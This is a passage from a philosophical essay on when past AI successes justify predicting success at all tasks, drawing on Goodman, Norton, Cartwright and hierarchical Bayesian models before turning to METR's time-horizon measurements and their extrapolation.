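If Block is right, whether success in one case supports a prediction about another depends on what is being predicted. Scientists have found the same particles and forces in rocks, rivers and kidneys, so these things are as alike in being physically realized as emeralds from two continents, even though phenomena in general seem far more varied than samples of jade. But phenomena look more like jade when the prediction is that people can find an explanation, because turbulence and cancer are hard to explain for different reasons. Consciousness could differ from other phenomena in both respects.

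Cognitive tasks are grouped together because people do them by thinking. The group is a little like the class of sleeping pills, which Block uses as an example. Secobarbital and diazepam both cause sleep, but they are chemically different and work in different ways. If a laboratory found that every sleeping pill it tested caused cancer, but had tested only secobarbital, it would have little reason to suspect diazepam. Similarly, a human brain does arithmetic and recognizes faces, but a machine may need quite different abilities for the two. Pocket calculators were better than people at arithmetic decades before any machine could recognize faces reliably.

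Which tasks are alike can also depend on the method. When programmers wrote the rules by hand, translating a letter and summarizing it required separate programs. A language model can do both after the same training, so for language models they may be a single kind of task. The Disney Principle gives some reason to expect more of this, since there may be only a few ways to build a machine that can prove theorems and also write good software. But we have to measure many systems on many tasks to learn how far such similarities extend, because the definition of "cognitive task" doesn't settle it.

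### Repetition and variety

Someone who is unsure whether tasks are like jade or like emerald can still estimate how much evidence a record of successes provides. Suppose AI will eventually either master a given kind of task completely or fail at it completely. Suppose also that this person assigns a probability of 0.3 to all kinds having the same outcome, with success and failure equally likely, and 0.7 to the kinds being independent, each with an even chance of success.

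AI then has a 50% chance of mastering the first kind. The chance that it masters both the first and the second is 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.325. So once AI has mastered the first kind, its chance of mastering the second is 0.325 / 0.5, or 65%.

Further successes within the first kind leave that figure at 65%. The first success already established that AI masters that kind, so the millionth adds nothing. Successes in new kinds do add something. After k kinds have all succeeded, the chance for the next is:

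P(next kind succeeds) = (0.15 + 0.7/2ᵏ⁺¹)/(0.15 + 0.7/2ᵏ)

| Kinds mastered, with no failures | Next kind succeeds | All kinds share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 65% | 30% |
| 2 | 73% | 46% |
| 3 | 82% | 63% |
| 5 | 94% | 87% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The first success doesn't make a shared fate any more likely, because it had an even chance under both hypotheses. The second does, because it was certain only if the kinds share a fate. If there are very many kinds, the last column also gives the rough probability that AI will master every kind, once it has mastered at least one. That probability is about 30% after one success and about 87% after five.

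If we ignore the differences between kinds of task, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at the next task at 101/102 after a hundred straight wins at chess, even if the next task is childcare. The rule is sound if all tasks are exchangeable, but here only tasks of the same kind are.

The 0.3 is only an illustration, and a sceptic might start much lower. If the starting probability that all kinds share the same fate is 0.01, mastering five kinds raises the chance of mastering the next from 50% to only 57%, though mastering ten raises it to 92%. Even a strong sceptic can therefore be persuaded by success in enough different kinds of case, but not by any number of further successes within the same kinds.

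The model gives too much weight to failures. If five kinds succeed and the sixth fails, the kinds do not share a fate, and the chance for the seventh drops to 50%, as if the five successes had never happened. A more sensible version would also use the record to estimate how often kinds succeed. In practice, success or failure within a kind is rarely complete, so some repetition within a kind is useful.

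The hardest part is counting the kinds. Suppose the record consists of successes at chess, checkers, Go, shogi and backgammon. If these are five kinds, the chance of success at the next kind is 94%, but if they are all one kind, "board games", it is 65%. Two people who agree about every game could therefore make different forecasts because they group the games differently.

### Learning how much a class varies

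People can also learn from experience how alike the members of a class are likely to be. In 1955 Goodman described a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. They then draw one black marble from the next bag and reasonably infer that the rest are black too. One marble would normally be very weak evidence for this, but the earlier bags supported the claim that each bag in the stack holds marbles of only one colour. Goodman called this kind of claim an overhypothesis.

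Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned this into mathematics. A hierarchical Bayesian model assigns probabilities at several levels at once, in this case to the share of black marbles in each bag and also to how the bags in the stack vary. Two numbers describe the stack. β is the average share of black marbles across all the bags, and α is small if each bag tends to be a single colour and large if each bag is a mixture close to the average. For given values of α and β, after n draws from a new bag, k of them black:

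P(next marble is black) = (αβ + k)/(α + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case where α is 2 and β is 1/2. If α is 0.1 and β is 1/2, one black marble raises the chance that the next is black from 50% to 95%. If α is 10 and β is 1/4, one black marble raises it only from 25% to 32%, and twenty in a row raise it only to 75%.

The model estimates α and β from the other bags. When Kemp and colleagues gave it data from ten all-white and ten all-black bags, it predicted from one black marble that a new bag was almost entirely black. After twenty mixed bags, one black marble had much less effect on the prediction. A simpler model with fixed values of α and β treated the new bag the same way in both cases, because it could not learn from the other bags.

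Goodman's overhypothesis, that each bag contains marbles of only one colour, supports inferences only within a bag. If half the bags are black and half are white, someone can learn a bag's colour from one marble and still have no idea of the next bag's colour. In the calculation about tasks, each kind of task is like a bag of a single colour, and 0.3 is the probability of a further overhypothesis, that every bag in the stack has the same colour.

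One could test whether a method that succeeds at some kinds of task tends to succeed at the rest by looking at earlier AI methods. Early search programs and expert systems each succeeded at some kinds of task and failed at others, which is a reason to expect that neural networks will too. But two methods are a small sample, and neural networks have already succeeded at many more kinds of task than either of them.

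A hierarchical model still needs a starting assumption at the top, so it doesn't solve Hume's problem. Kemp and colleagues suggest adding levels until the highest is simple enough that it could plausibly be innate. Their main results changed little when they varied the assumption at the top.

### The metal and the islanders

In the nineteenth century, Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a complete induction, while in other cases a vast number of instances, with no known exception, do very little to establish a general claim. Goodman's examples of copper and third sons show the same contrast.

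Thagard and Nisbett (1982), in *Variability and confirmation*, argued that the number of examples we need before generalizing depends on how much we believe things of that kind vary in properties of that kind. Samples of a chemical element rarely differ in whether they conduct electricity, so one is enough. Animals of one species may differ in colour, so it is wise to look at more of them. The kind of property matters because the members of a class can be nearly identical in one respect and very different in another.

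In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) tested whether people reason this way. They asked 46 University of Michigan students, most of whom had never taken a statistics course, to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The students read about an unfamiliar bird that was blue and nested in a eucalyptus tree, a man from a local tribe who was brown-skinned and obese, and a rare element that burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. For each property, they estimated what percentage of all such birds, tribesmen or samples of the element would share it. Different students read about one, three or twenty examples of each, and all the examples had the property.

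The students' most common estimate was that 100% of the element would conduct electricity, whether they had read about one sample or twenty. They were just as ready to infer from one brown-skinned tribesman that the whole tribe was brown-skinned. But they were reluctant to conclude that the tribe was obese, and their estimates for obesity clearly depended on the number of examples. Across all three sample sizes, estimates averaged about 94% for conducting electricity and 58% for obesity.

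The students' reasons fit Thagard and Nisbett's account. For the element's conductivity, 31 of the 46 said samples of an element are alike in such properties, and 8 mentioned ways they might differ. For obesity, 5 said the tribesmen would be alike and 31 said they would differ. Students who expected more uniformity also gave higher estimates. Kemp and colleagues later reproduced the pattern with their model, using data on twenty imaginary tribes in which skin colour was uniform within each tribe and obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%.

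The experiment shows that people adjust for variability, but they may still misjudge it. In 1980 George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed Princeton and Rutgers students a video of a young man making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and asked how many of a hundred others would choose the same. The students generalized more from his choice if they thought he attended the other university. Nisbett and colleagues saw a similar difference between Michigan and Ohio State, although it was small enough to be due to chance. They also found that students generalized more if they had first listed the most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university.

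People seem to see more variety in groups they know well, and something similar may happen with work. A nurse may think of a shift as dozens of very different tasks, while a programmer who has never worked on a ward sees only a few. The nurse knows the job better but may overestimate how much the differences would matter to a machine.

### Dividing any class into kinds

If a class counts as heterogeneous whenever someone can divide it, every class is heterogeneous. A sceptic can divide emeralds by continent, or tasks by whether AI did them before 2027, and then object that success in one group is no evidence about the other. An optimist can likewise inflate the evidence by counting fifty board games as fifty kinds of task, which would make success at everything look nearly certain.

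Dividing a class into two kinds weakens an induction only if there is reason to think that the kinds are unlikely to succeed or fail together for some common reason. If s is the probability that they do, and each kind on its own has an even chance of success, then once the first succeeds, the second has a (1 + s)/2 chance of success. With an s of 0.3, this is 65%. For the colour of African and non-African emeralds, most people would put s above 0.99, so evidence about one group carries over almost completely to the other.

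Kim's reason in the case of jade is that structure affects a mineral's properties. Experience with similar divisions can also help. Geologists have compared many minerals from different places and know that a border rarely makes much difference to a mineral's basic properties. One can often check directly, by looking at some nephrite or trying the AI system on the other kind of task.

None of this defines "heterogeneous" in a way that a determined sceptic would have to accept. Block suspects that nobody can explain either real resemblance or projectible properties without relying on the other. Goodman's puzzle about "grue" raises the same difficulty, yet people can still tell most good inductions from bad ones.

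When a sceptic says that AI's success at some tasks doesn't extend to others, it helps to ask when and why they made that distinction. A sceptic might predict that AI will struggle with tasks whose results take years to judge, because a system that learns by trial and error needs to find out quickly whether it succeeded. That gives a reason to expect a difference, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong. If the sceptic calls each task easy only after AI succeeds at it, the distinction gives no reason to expect AI to fail at the next one.

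## What must be true of a domain for the induction to be justified

Chemists needed only a few samples to establish that bismuth melts at 271°C. But if a few pieces of wax melted at 91°C, it would be rash to conclude that all wax does. Both inferences have the same form: some samples of A melt at this temperature, so all samples of A do.

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no rule of the form "some As are B, so all As are B" is valid everywhere. He compares inferring the melting point of all bismuth from some samples with making the same inference about wax. The inference is good for bismuth because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. It fails for wax because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which melt at different temperatures. Norton thinks that every good induction is justified by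 some such fact about its own subject.

Thagard and Nisbett made a similar point about how people generalize, but Norton's point is about when generalizing is justified. The uniformity of elements justifies the inference about bismuth even if the chemist has never thought about that uniformity. A chemist who generalized about wax because he mistook it for an element would still be making a bad inference.

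### What a licence covers

The fact about elements covers only some properties. Samples of bismuth can have any shape, so one cube of bismuth is no evidence that all bismuth is cubic. The fact also has exceptions, which is why Norton says only that samples of an element are "generally" alike. Sulfur, for example, exists in several forms with different melting points. Anyone who generalizes from one sample is assuming that the element isn't like sulfur in this respect. Finding out whether the element has other forms would test that assumption better than melting another ten pieces from the same jar.

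Norton argues that the general rule can't be saved by restricting it to As that are uniform, because nobody can explain what "uniform" means here without mentioning particular facts about things like bismuth and wax. Without such facts, it just means "such that the rule works". Mill proposed that the course of nature is uniform, but nature is uniform only in some respects, and Mill's principle doesn't specify which. Bertrand Russell proposed more definite postulates, including one that rules out action at a distance. But if all induction depended on that postulate, nobody could learn from experience in a universe where distant things affected each other directly.

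Learning more about a subject can therefore improve people's inductions without giving them any new rule of inference. Before modern chemistry, it was hard to know which properties would be the same in every sample of a substance, or what to conclude from failure. People had failed both to turn lead into gold and to make organic substances from inorganic ones. Chemists eventually learned that the first is impossible by chemical means and that the second only needed better methods. Someone who argues from AI's past failures that it will never do a certain task also needs a reason to think that the task is like turning lead into gold.

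### Where the licences come from

One objection is that the chemist has to learn that elements are uniform, presumably by another induction. That induction must be justified by some further fact, which someone must also have learned, and so on, in a regress that looks like Hume's problem again.

Norton agrees that there is a regress but thinks it is much less harmful than the one for universal rules. If people justify a rule of induction by its past successes, they must rely either on the same rule, which is circular, or on a second rule that needs a third. Nobody reasons this way for more than a step or two, whereas scientists routinely trace one fact back to others. Physicists, for example, explain the uniformity of elements by the behaviour of electrons in atoms, for which they have separate evidence. Norton leaves open where such chains end. They might end in plain facts of experience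 or turn out to be circular, but he argues that nobody has shown that the ending must be a problem.

In *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Skeels describes a shorter answer, in which the regress stops as soon as it reaches a fact, because only beliefs and uses of rules need justification. This seems too quick, because a chemist deciding whether to trust an inference needs some reason to believe that elements are uniform, even if the uniformity itself needs no justification.

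So Norton probably hasn't solved Hume's problem. But his theory helps with the narrower problem of telling good inductions from bad ones, because it gives us something to look for.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian, who represents degrees of belief as probabilities and updates them on evidence, doesn't need Norton's theory to explain why we can generalize from samples about the melting point of bismuth but not that of wax. "All samples melt at the same temperature" gets a high prior for an element and a low one for wax, and Haldane's formula then updates that prior on the observed samples. Kemp and colleagues' model could even estimate the prior for one element from data on others.

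Norton answers that the Bayesian method seems universal only because very little follows from it until someone assigns the probabilities. He asks whether seeing a white swan supports the claim that all swans are white. As with the planter's seeds, the answer depends on how likely we were to see a white swan if the claim is false. That likelihood depends on facts about swans, which the probability calculus can't supply.

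Norton also argues that some beliefs don't fit the probability calculus. According to the now-abandoned steady state theory, new hydrogen atoms appear at random throughout an infinite space, with no region favoured. Every cubic mile must then have the same probability of containing the next atom, but these probabilities can't add up to 1, because their sum is infinite if each is positive and zero if each is zero. Norton's later book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, repeats his claim that all the standard arguments for treating inductive support as probability are circular.

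Many Bayesians would dispute that charge, and few practical questions involve an infinite space with no favoured region. This dispute matters little for the claims about science and AI, because a Bayesian who gives "AI will do every task" a high prior still has to say what tasks have in common that would justify that prior, as Norton also requires.

### A banknote in the wind

Physics has perhaps the best record of success of any science, but Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, argues that even this record doesn't show that the laws of physics hold everywhere. Her main example is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, which predicts the fall of a metal ball very accurately. But in a case she takes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, the wind sweeps a thousand-dollar bill across St Stephen's Square in Vienna. Nobody can calculate where the bill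 will land, because nobody has a model of the forces the wind exerts on it.

Most physicists would say that the law still holds and that the calculation is just too hard. Cartwright asks what justifies this belief. The accurate predictions all come from situations that fit physicists' models, so they show only that the law is true of such situations. Often people have arranged the fit. Hospitals that examine stroke patients with very sensitive magnetic detectors do it inside a metal room that blocks other magnetism. Engineers build aeroplanes to fit models that they know work, whereas the banknote "comes as it comes". And when a situation fits no model, physicists don't count it against the law, because they never managed to apply the law to it, much as people don't count AI's failures against it when they say it just hasn't succeeded yet.

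Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* quotes a rule Cartwright later proposed for how far to generalize. If all the successes lie inside a recognizable boundary, and there is good reason to think the boundary might matter, people should not generalize beyond it without a compelling reason.

Hoefer objects that this comes close to saying that laws hold only where someone has shown they do, which is a refusal to make inductions. To satisfy Cartwright, a physicist would have to derive the behaviour of banknotes and car engines from the laws governing atoms. Hoefer thinks that demand is unreasonable, because one can believe that the atoms in an engine obey those laws without being able to do the calculation. His main positive argument is that everything around us consists of the same few kinds of particle. A hydrogen atom in a laboratory instrument is much the same as one in a living room, so if mathematical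 laws govern the first, they probably govern the second. He also points out that nothing can shield an object from gravity, so the evidence for gravity doesn't come only from carefully isolated systems.

In her reply, Cartwright accepts that a theory holds wherever its concepts can describe everything relevant, inside or outside the laboratory. But an atom in a living room is subject to different influences from one in an instrument, and she doubts that physicists can always express those influences in the terms their equations require.

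Hoefer makes one large concession. He thinks today's fundamental theories are false in some respects, and he is defending the better theories that he expects to replace them. If physics were already finished and had nothing better to offer, he would grant that Cartwright's view was more accurate. (Another defender of universal laws, Lawrence Sklar, does hold that current quantum theories are nearly true everywhere.)

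Hoefer seems to have the better argument about physics, because he relies on the shared composition of things, which is the kind of fact that Norton requires, and not just on a count of successful predictions. But Cartwright's warning is harder to answer in the case of AI. Nobody has found a short list of ingredients that make up all cognitive tasks the way a few kinds of particle make up ordinary matter. People also arrange the conditions in which AI succeeds. A programming test may come with a complete description of the problem and an automatic check of the answer, while a real programmer may have only a vague request from a client who doesn't know what they want.

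### Four conditions for a universal induction

Norton's and Cartwright's arguments suggest what has to be true before a run of successes can support a claim about every case:

1. The successes have a common cause. Samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature because the same atoms are bound together in the same way. If ten successes had ten unrelated causes, they would say little about an eleventh case.
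2. The cause also operates in the unobserved cases, and nothing there prevents it from working. The structure that makes jadeite green is absent from nephrite, the other mineral called jade. Gravity does act on the banknote, but so does the wind.
3. Nobody chose the cases because they were successes, or because they had some feature that makes success easier.
4. The conclusion reaches no further than the cause does. The structure of bismuth supports a claim about its melting point at ordinary pressure, but under high pressure bismuth melts at a lower temperature.

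A fair sample can support the claim that nearly all cases in a domain will be successes, even if nobody knows what causes the successes. But nobody can draw a fair sample of all the tasks or phenomena people will ever care about, so the universal claims about science and AI depend heavily on finding a cause.

Papineau's argument for the completeness of physics meets this standard fairly well, because the nerve cells physiologists haven't examined work by the same processes as the ones they have examined. The claim that science will explain everything meets it less well, because things made of the same materials can differ in how easy they are to explain.

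### The brain and the universal computer

Optimists about AI often appeal to the human brain, which is a physical object. So some arrangement of matter can do every task that people do by thinking, and perhaps engineers can build another.

This is a good argument for possibility. It requires that physical processes in the brain produce what people say and do, but not that consciousness is physical. Someone who thinks a non-physical mind steers the neurons would reject the argument, but physiological evidence counts against that view.

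The brain's existence is better evidence that each human task is possible for some machine than that a single machine could do them all, because no one brain does every human task. It also doesn't show that a digital computer can do what a brain does, that today's methods will lead to such a machine, or that anyone will build one by a particular date. Birds showed people for thousands of years that objects heavier than air can fly, but the first successful aeroplane didn't come until 1903.

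A second fact, the universality of computation, supports the inference from brains to digital computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and he proved that one such machine can imitate any other when given a description of the other as its program. An ordinary computer with enough memory can do the same. Almost all computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that any step-by-step procedure can run on such a machine. So if the processes in a brain can be written as a procedure, a computer could in principle carry them out, however little it resembles a brain.

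The argument from universality assumes that everything the brain does is computable. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but thinks it does something no Turing machine can do. Most people in the field disagree, and there is no good evidence of such a process in the brain. Even if Penrose is wrong, we can't infer from universality how to find the right program, how long it would take to run, or whether training could produce it.

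*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses similar distinctions to sort arguments for doubting that language models can reach human level. Some skeptics say that no program could do it, and others say that a program could but would take far too long. Others accept that a fast program exists but deny that a language model could learn it from a feasible amount of data, or could represent it at all. Still others hold that human language isn't a computational process. Universality answers only skeptics who think that a suitable program exists but that digital computers are the wrong kind of machine to run it.

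The brain and universality together make it quite likely that, for any task people can do by thinking, some possible program could do it too. This argument doesn't rely on AI's past successes and would have been about as good in 1950. To predict that such programs will exist, one must also expect people to keep looking for them and to have methods that can find them.

### Tasks that rule out the literal "all"

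No program can sort all the truths of arithmetic from the falsehoods, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "it stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "it runs forever", D stops. When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such program can exist.

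This result depends on what counts as one task. For any single yes-or-no question, some program gives the right answer, since one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no". So if each question is its own task, each task trivially has some program that does it, although nobody may know which. The halting problem is unsolvable only when one program must answer all the questions. As with arithmetic, this leaves open whether AI will do every task people can do.

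The no-free-lunch theorems set a different limit, on learning from examples. If a learner has to find a rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each of eight possible inputs, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. After the learner has seen the right answers for seven inputs, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth, so any prediction is right under one and wrong under the other. The same holds for more inputs. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning method gets half of the unseen cases right, which is no better than tossing a coin.

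The theorems therefore rule out a method that learns every conceivable rule well. But this is a weak limit on practical AI, because nearly all conceivable rules are patternless, and no person could learn them either. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that although no method is best on an arbitrary problem, a good model exists for any particular computable function. How well a method learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, look for the same features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

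This is close to a mathematical version of Norton's view. A learning method does well where its bias matches the facts of the domain, and no bias matches every possible domain. The theorems don't establish how many of the tasks people care about would suit a single bias, but the range of things neural networks now do suggests that a great many would.

### The claim that AI by learning is intractable

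van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go much further. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but they say they have proved that building a human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. This means that the time and data needed would grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the AI had to deal with that nobody could ever supply them. They conclude that systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" and almost certainly nothing like a human mind.

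Their argument is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Each item of data pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that does slightly better than chance at choosing behaviour a person might show:

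Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set that people might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the chance that a random choice would be human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the problem is hard under such generous conditions, it must be harder for real engineers.

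The proof compares this problem with one that computer scientists already know to be hard. In that problem, someone is given examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts failed, it probably doesn't. Dr Ingenia's method would therefore solve the hard problem quickly. That is impossible on assumptions that most computer scientists accept, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

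Guerzhoy found a gap in this argument. The examples in the hard problem can follow almost any pattern, including one designed to be undetectable, so the proof works only if Dr Ingenia's method can learn from arbitrary data. But Dr Ingenia only needed to learn human behaviour, which is highly structured. A record of human chess moves, for instance, mostly follows the rules of chess. A method could learn from data like this and still fail on the output of a cryptographic function. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce, which is roughly what computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

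To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" throughout. The mathematics doesn't change, so the same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test collection, though they have done so since 2012. It would also show that computers can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

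Someone could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains patterns as hard to learn as the artificial ones, but that would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Unlearnable patterns that don't matter are also easy to find. For example, no one could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but that is hardly a failure to learn how people think. Guerzhoy notes that he hasn't proved the opposite, that learning human behaviour is tractable.

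The performance of language models is further evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion. The models learn from samples of human writing, and their replies to a page of text are suitable far more often than randomly chosen replies would be. Van Rooij and colleagues say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, and careful tests do find differences from people. But the standard in their theorem was only slightly better than chance. They could reply that the difficulty appears when situations become complex enough. That is consistent with the theorem, but because the theorem doesn't specify how complex, it can't support a forecast about the next few decades.

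Even a correct version of the proof wouldn't show that there are tasks AI can't do, because a machine doesn't have to behave like a person to be useful. For instance, a program can learn Go by playing against itself and win with moves that no person would have chosen.

Guerzhoy has also argued that physicalists should be wary of intractability arguments in general. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them was an intractable problem, then either an astronomically unlikely event happened here or computer scientists are wrong to assume that such problems have no fast solution. The simplest answer is that the problem was tractable. This is a fair challenge, but a single case is weak evidence about how hard the process was, because nobody could have asked the question on a planet where it failed. Evolution also had billions of years and didn't work by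 studying examples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't show that machine learning will succeed.

### Learning methods as the common cause

The best candidate for a fact that would justify the induction about AI is that its learning methods are general. A language model can do many kinds of task after the same training, so its successes plausibly have a common cause. There was no similar reason to think that AI's successes in the 1950s had one.

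Mathematicians have also proved that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions. Guerzhoy therefore thinks that many objections to language models are about what they can learn rather than what they can represent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that language models lack a model of how the world works. A big enough network could probably represent such a model, so the disagreement is about whether training on text would produce it.

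It is less clear how far the cause of AI's past successes extends to other domains. Training needs either enough good examples or a dependable way to score attempts, such as the rules of chess or a proof checker. Advice on raising a child can't be scored this way, and its results may take twenty years to appear. A system trained on other tasks may still give good advice, but success at chess and proofs doesn't show that it will. Companies also have reason to work first on tasks with plentiful data and checkable answers, so their successes may be weak evidence about other tasks.

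Past successes therefore support, roughly, the claim that training will master a task if people can supply enough examples or a reliable score, and if the task has a pattern that the network can find. This claim is very broad, but it doesn't cover every task. It also risks becoming as empty as "uniform" was in the rule about As and Bs, because people often learn that a task has a suitable pattern only when training succeeds. Early chemists had a similar problem. However many substances they melted, they couldn't tell which results would hold for every sample until they knew which substances were elements.

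## Extrapolating measured trends in AI instead of counting successes

Nobody can list in advance every task that AI will learn to do, but people can measure how fast AI is improving. Many forecasters therefore extrapolate measured trends instead of counting AI's successes.

Enumerative induction treats past cases as exchangeable, so their order doesn't matter, but shuffling the dates in a series of measurements destroys its trend. Extrapolating a trend also predicts a value at a date, such as a certain score in 2029, rather than supporting a claim about every case. A trend forecast for next year is much safer than one for ten years from now. By contrast, after a hundred seeds have sprouted, Laplace's rule gives the next seed and the ten-thousandth seed after it the same 99% chance of sprouting.

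Measuring has a clear advantage over counting successes because the data include the failures. A success rate of 60% already accounts for the 40% of attempts that failed, so nobody can leave them out by calling them "not yet" solved.

Extrapolating a trend still faces Goodman's puzzle about "grue", because infinitely many curves pass through any set of measured points, and they lead to different forecasts. Forecasters usually pick a simple curve, but what looks simple depends on the scale. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and a steepening curve on an ordinary one. To trust the line, a forecaster needs some reason to think that the causes of the trend, such as growing computing power and better training methods, will continue.

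### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure the trend tracks, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

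Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes 3 seconds, and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

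Next, the researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The researchers had no successful times for 21 of the tasks, so they estimated the lengths of those.

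Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. The models succeeded less often at longer tasks. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the length of the task, and β controls how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

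Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, a fivefold gap that is typical of the models in the study. Then β is about 0.86, and the curve predicts that the model will succeed at 64% of one-hour tasks, 20% of ten-hour tasks and 7% of forty-hour tasks.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues estimate the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

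A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not its chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

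### From one hour to a working month

In early 2025 the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues asked when the trend would reach a working month, which they counted as 167 hours. Going from one hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take about 52 months, until mid-2029. At four months per doubling, which was closer to the pace since 2024, it would take about 30 months, until the summer of 2027.

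Horizons have grown a great deal since then:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

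The last figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

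Going from a 40-hour working week to a working month requires about two more doublings. They would take seven or eight months at the recent pace and about fourteen months at the old one, so the trend now reaches a working month between mid-2027 and early 2028.

### How exact the measurements are

The individual horizons are much less exact than they look. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the intervals widened as models began to succeed at most of the tasks, because few tasks still distinguished the best models from one another. The essay *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models progressed in 2025. METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number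 that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR had made every horizon three times too long, every point on a logarithmic scale would be too high by the same amount, so the slope of the line, and therefore the doubling time, would still be right. The trend would reach a horizon of one working month 1.6 doublings later than predicted, which is eleven months at the old pace and about six at the recent one.

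*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, supports this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

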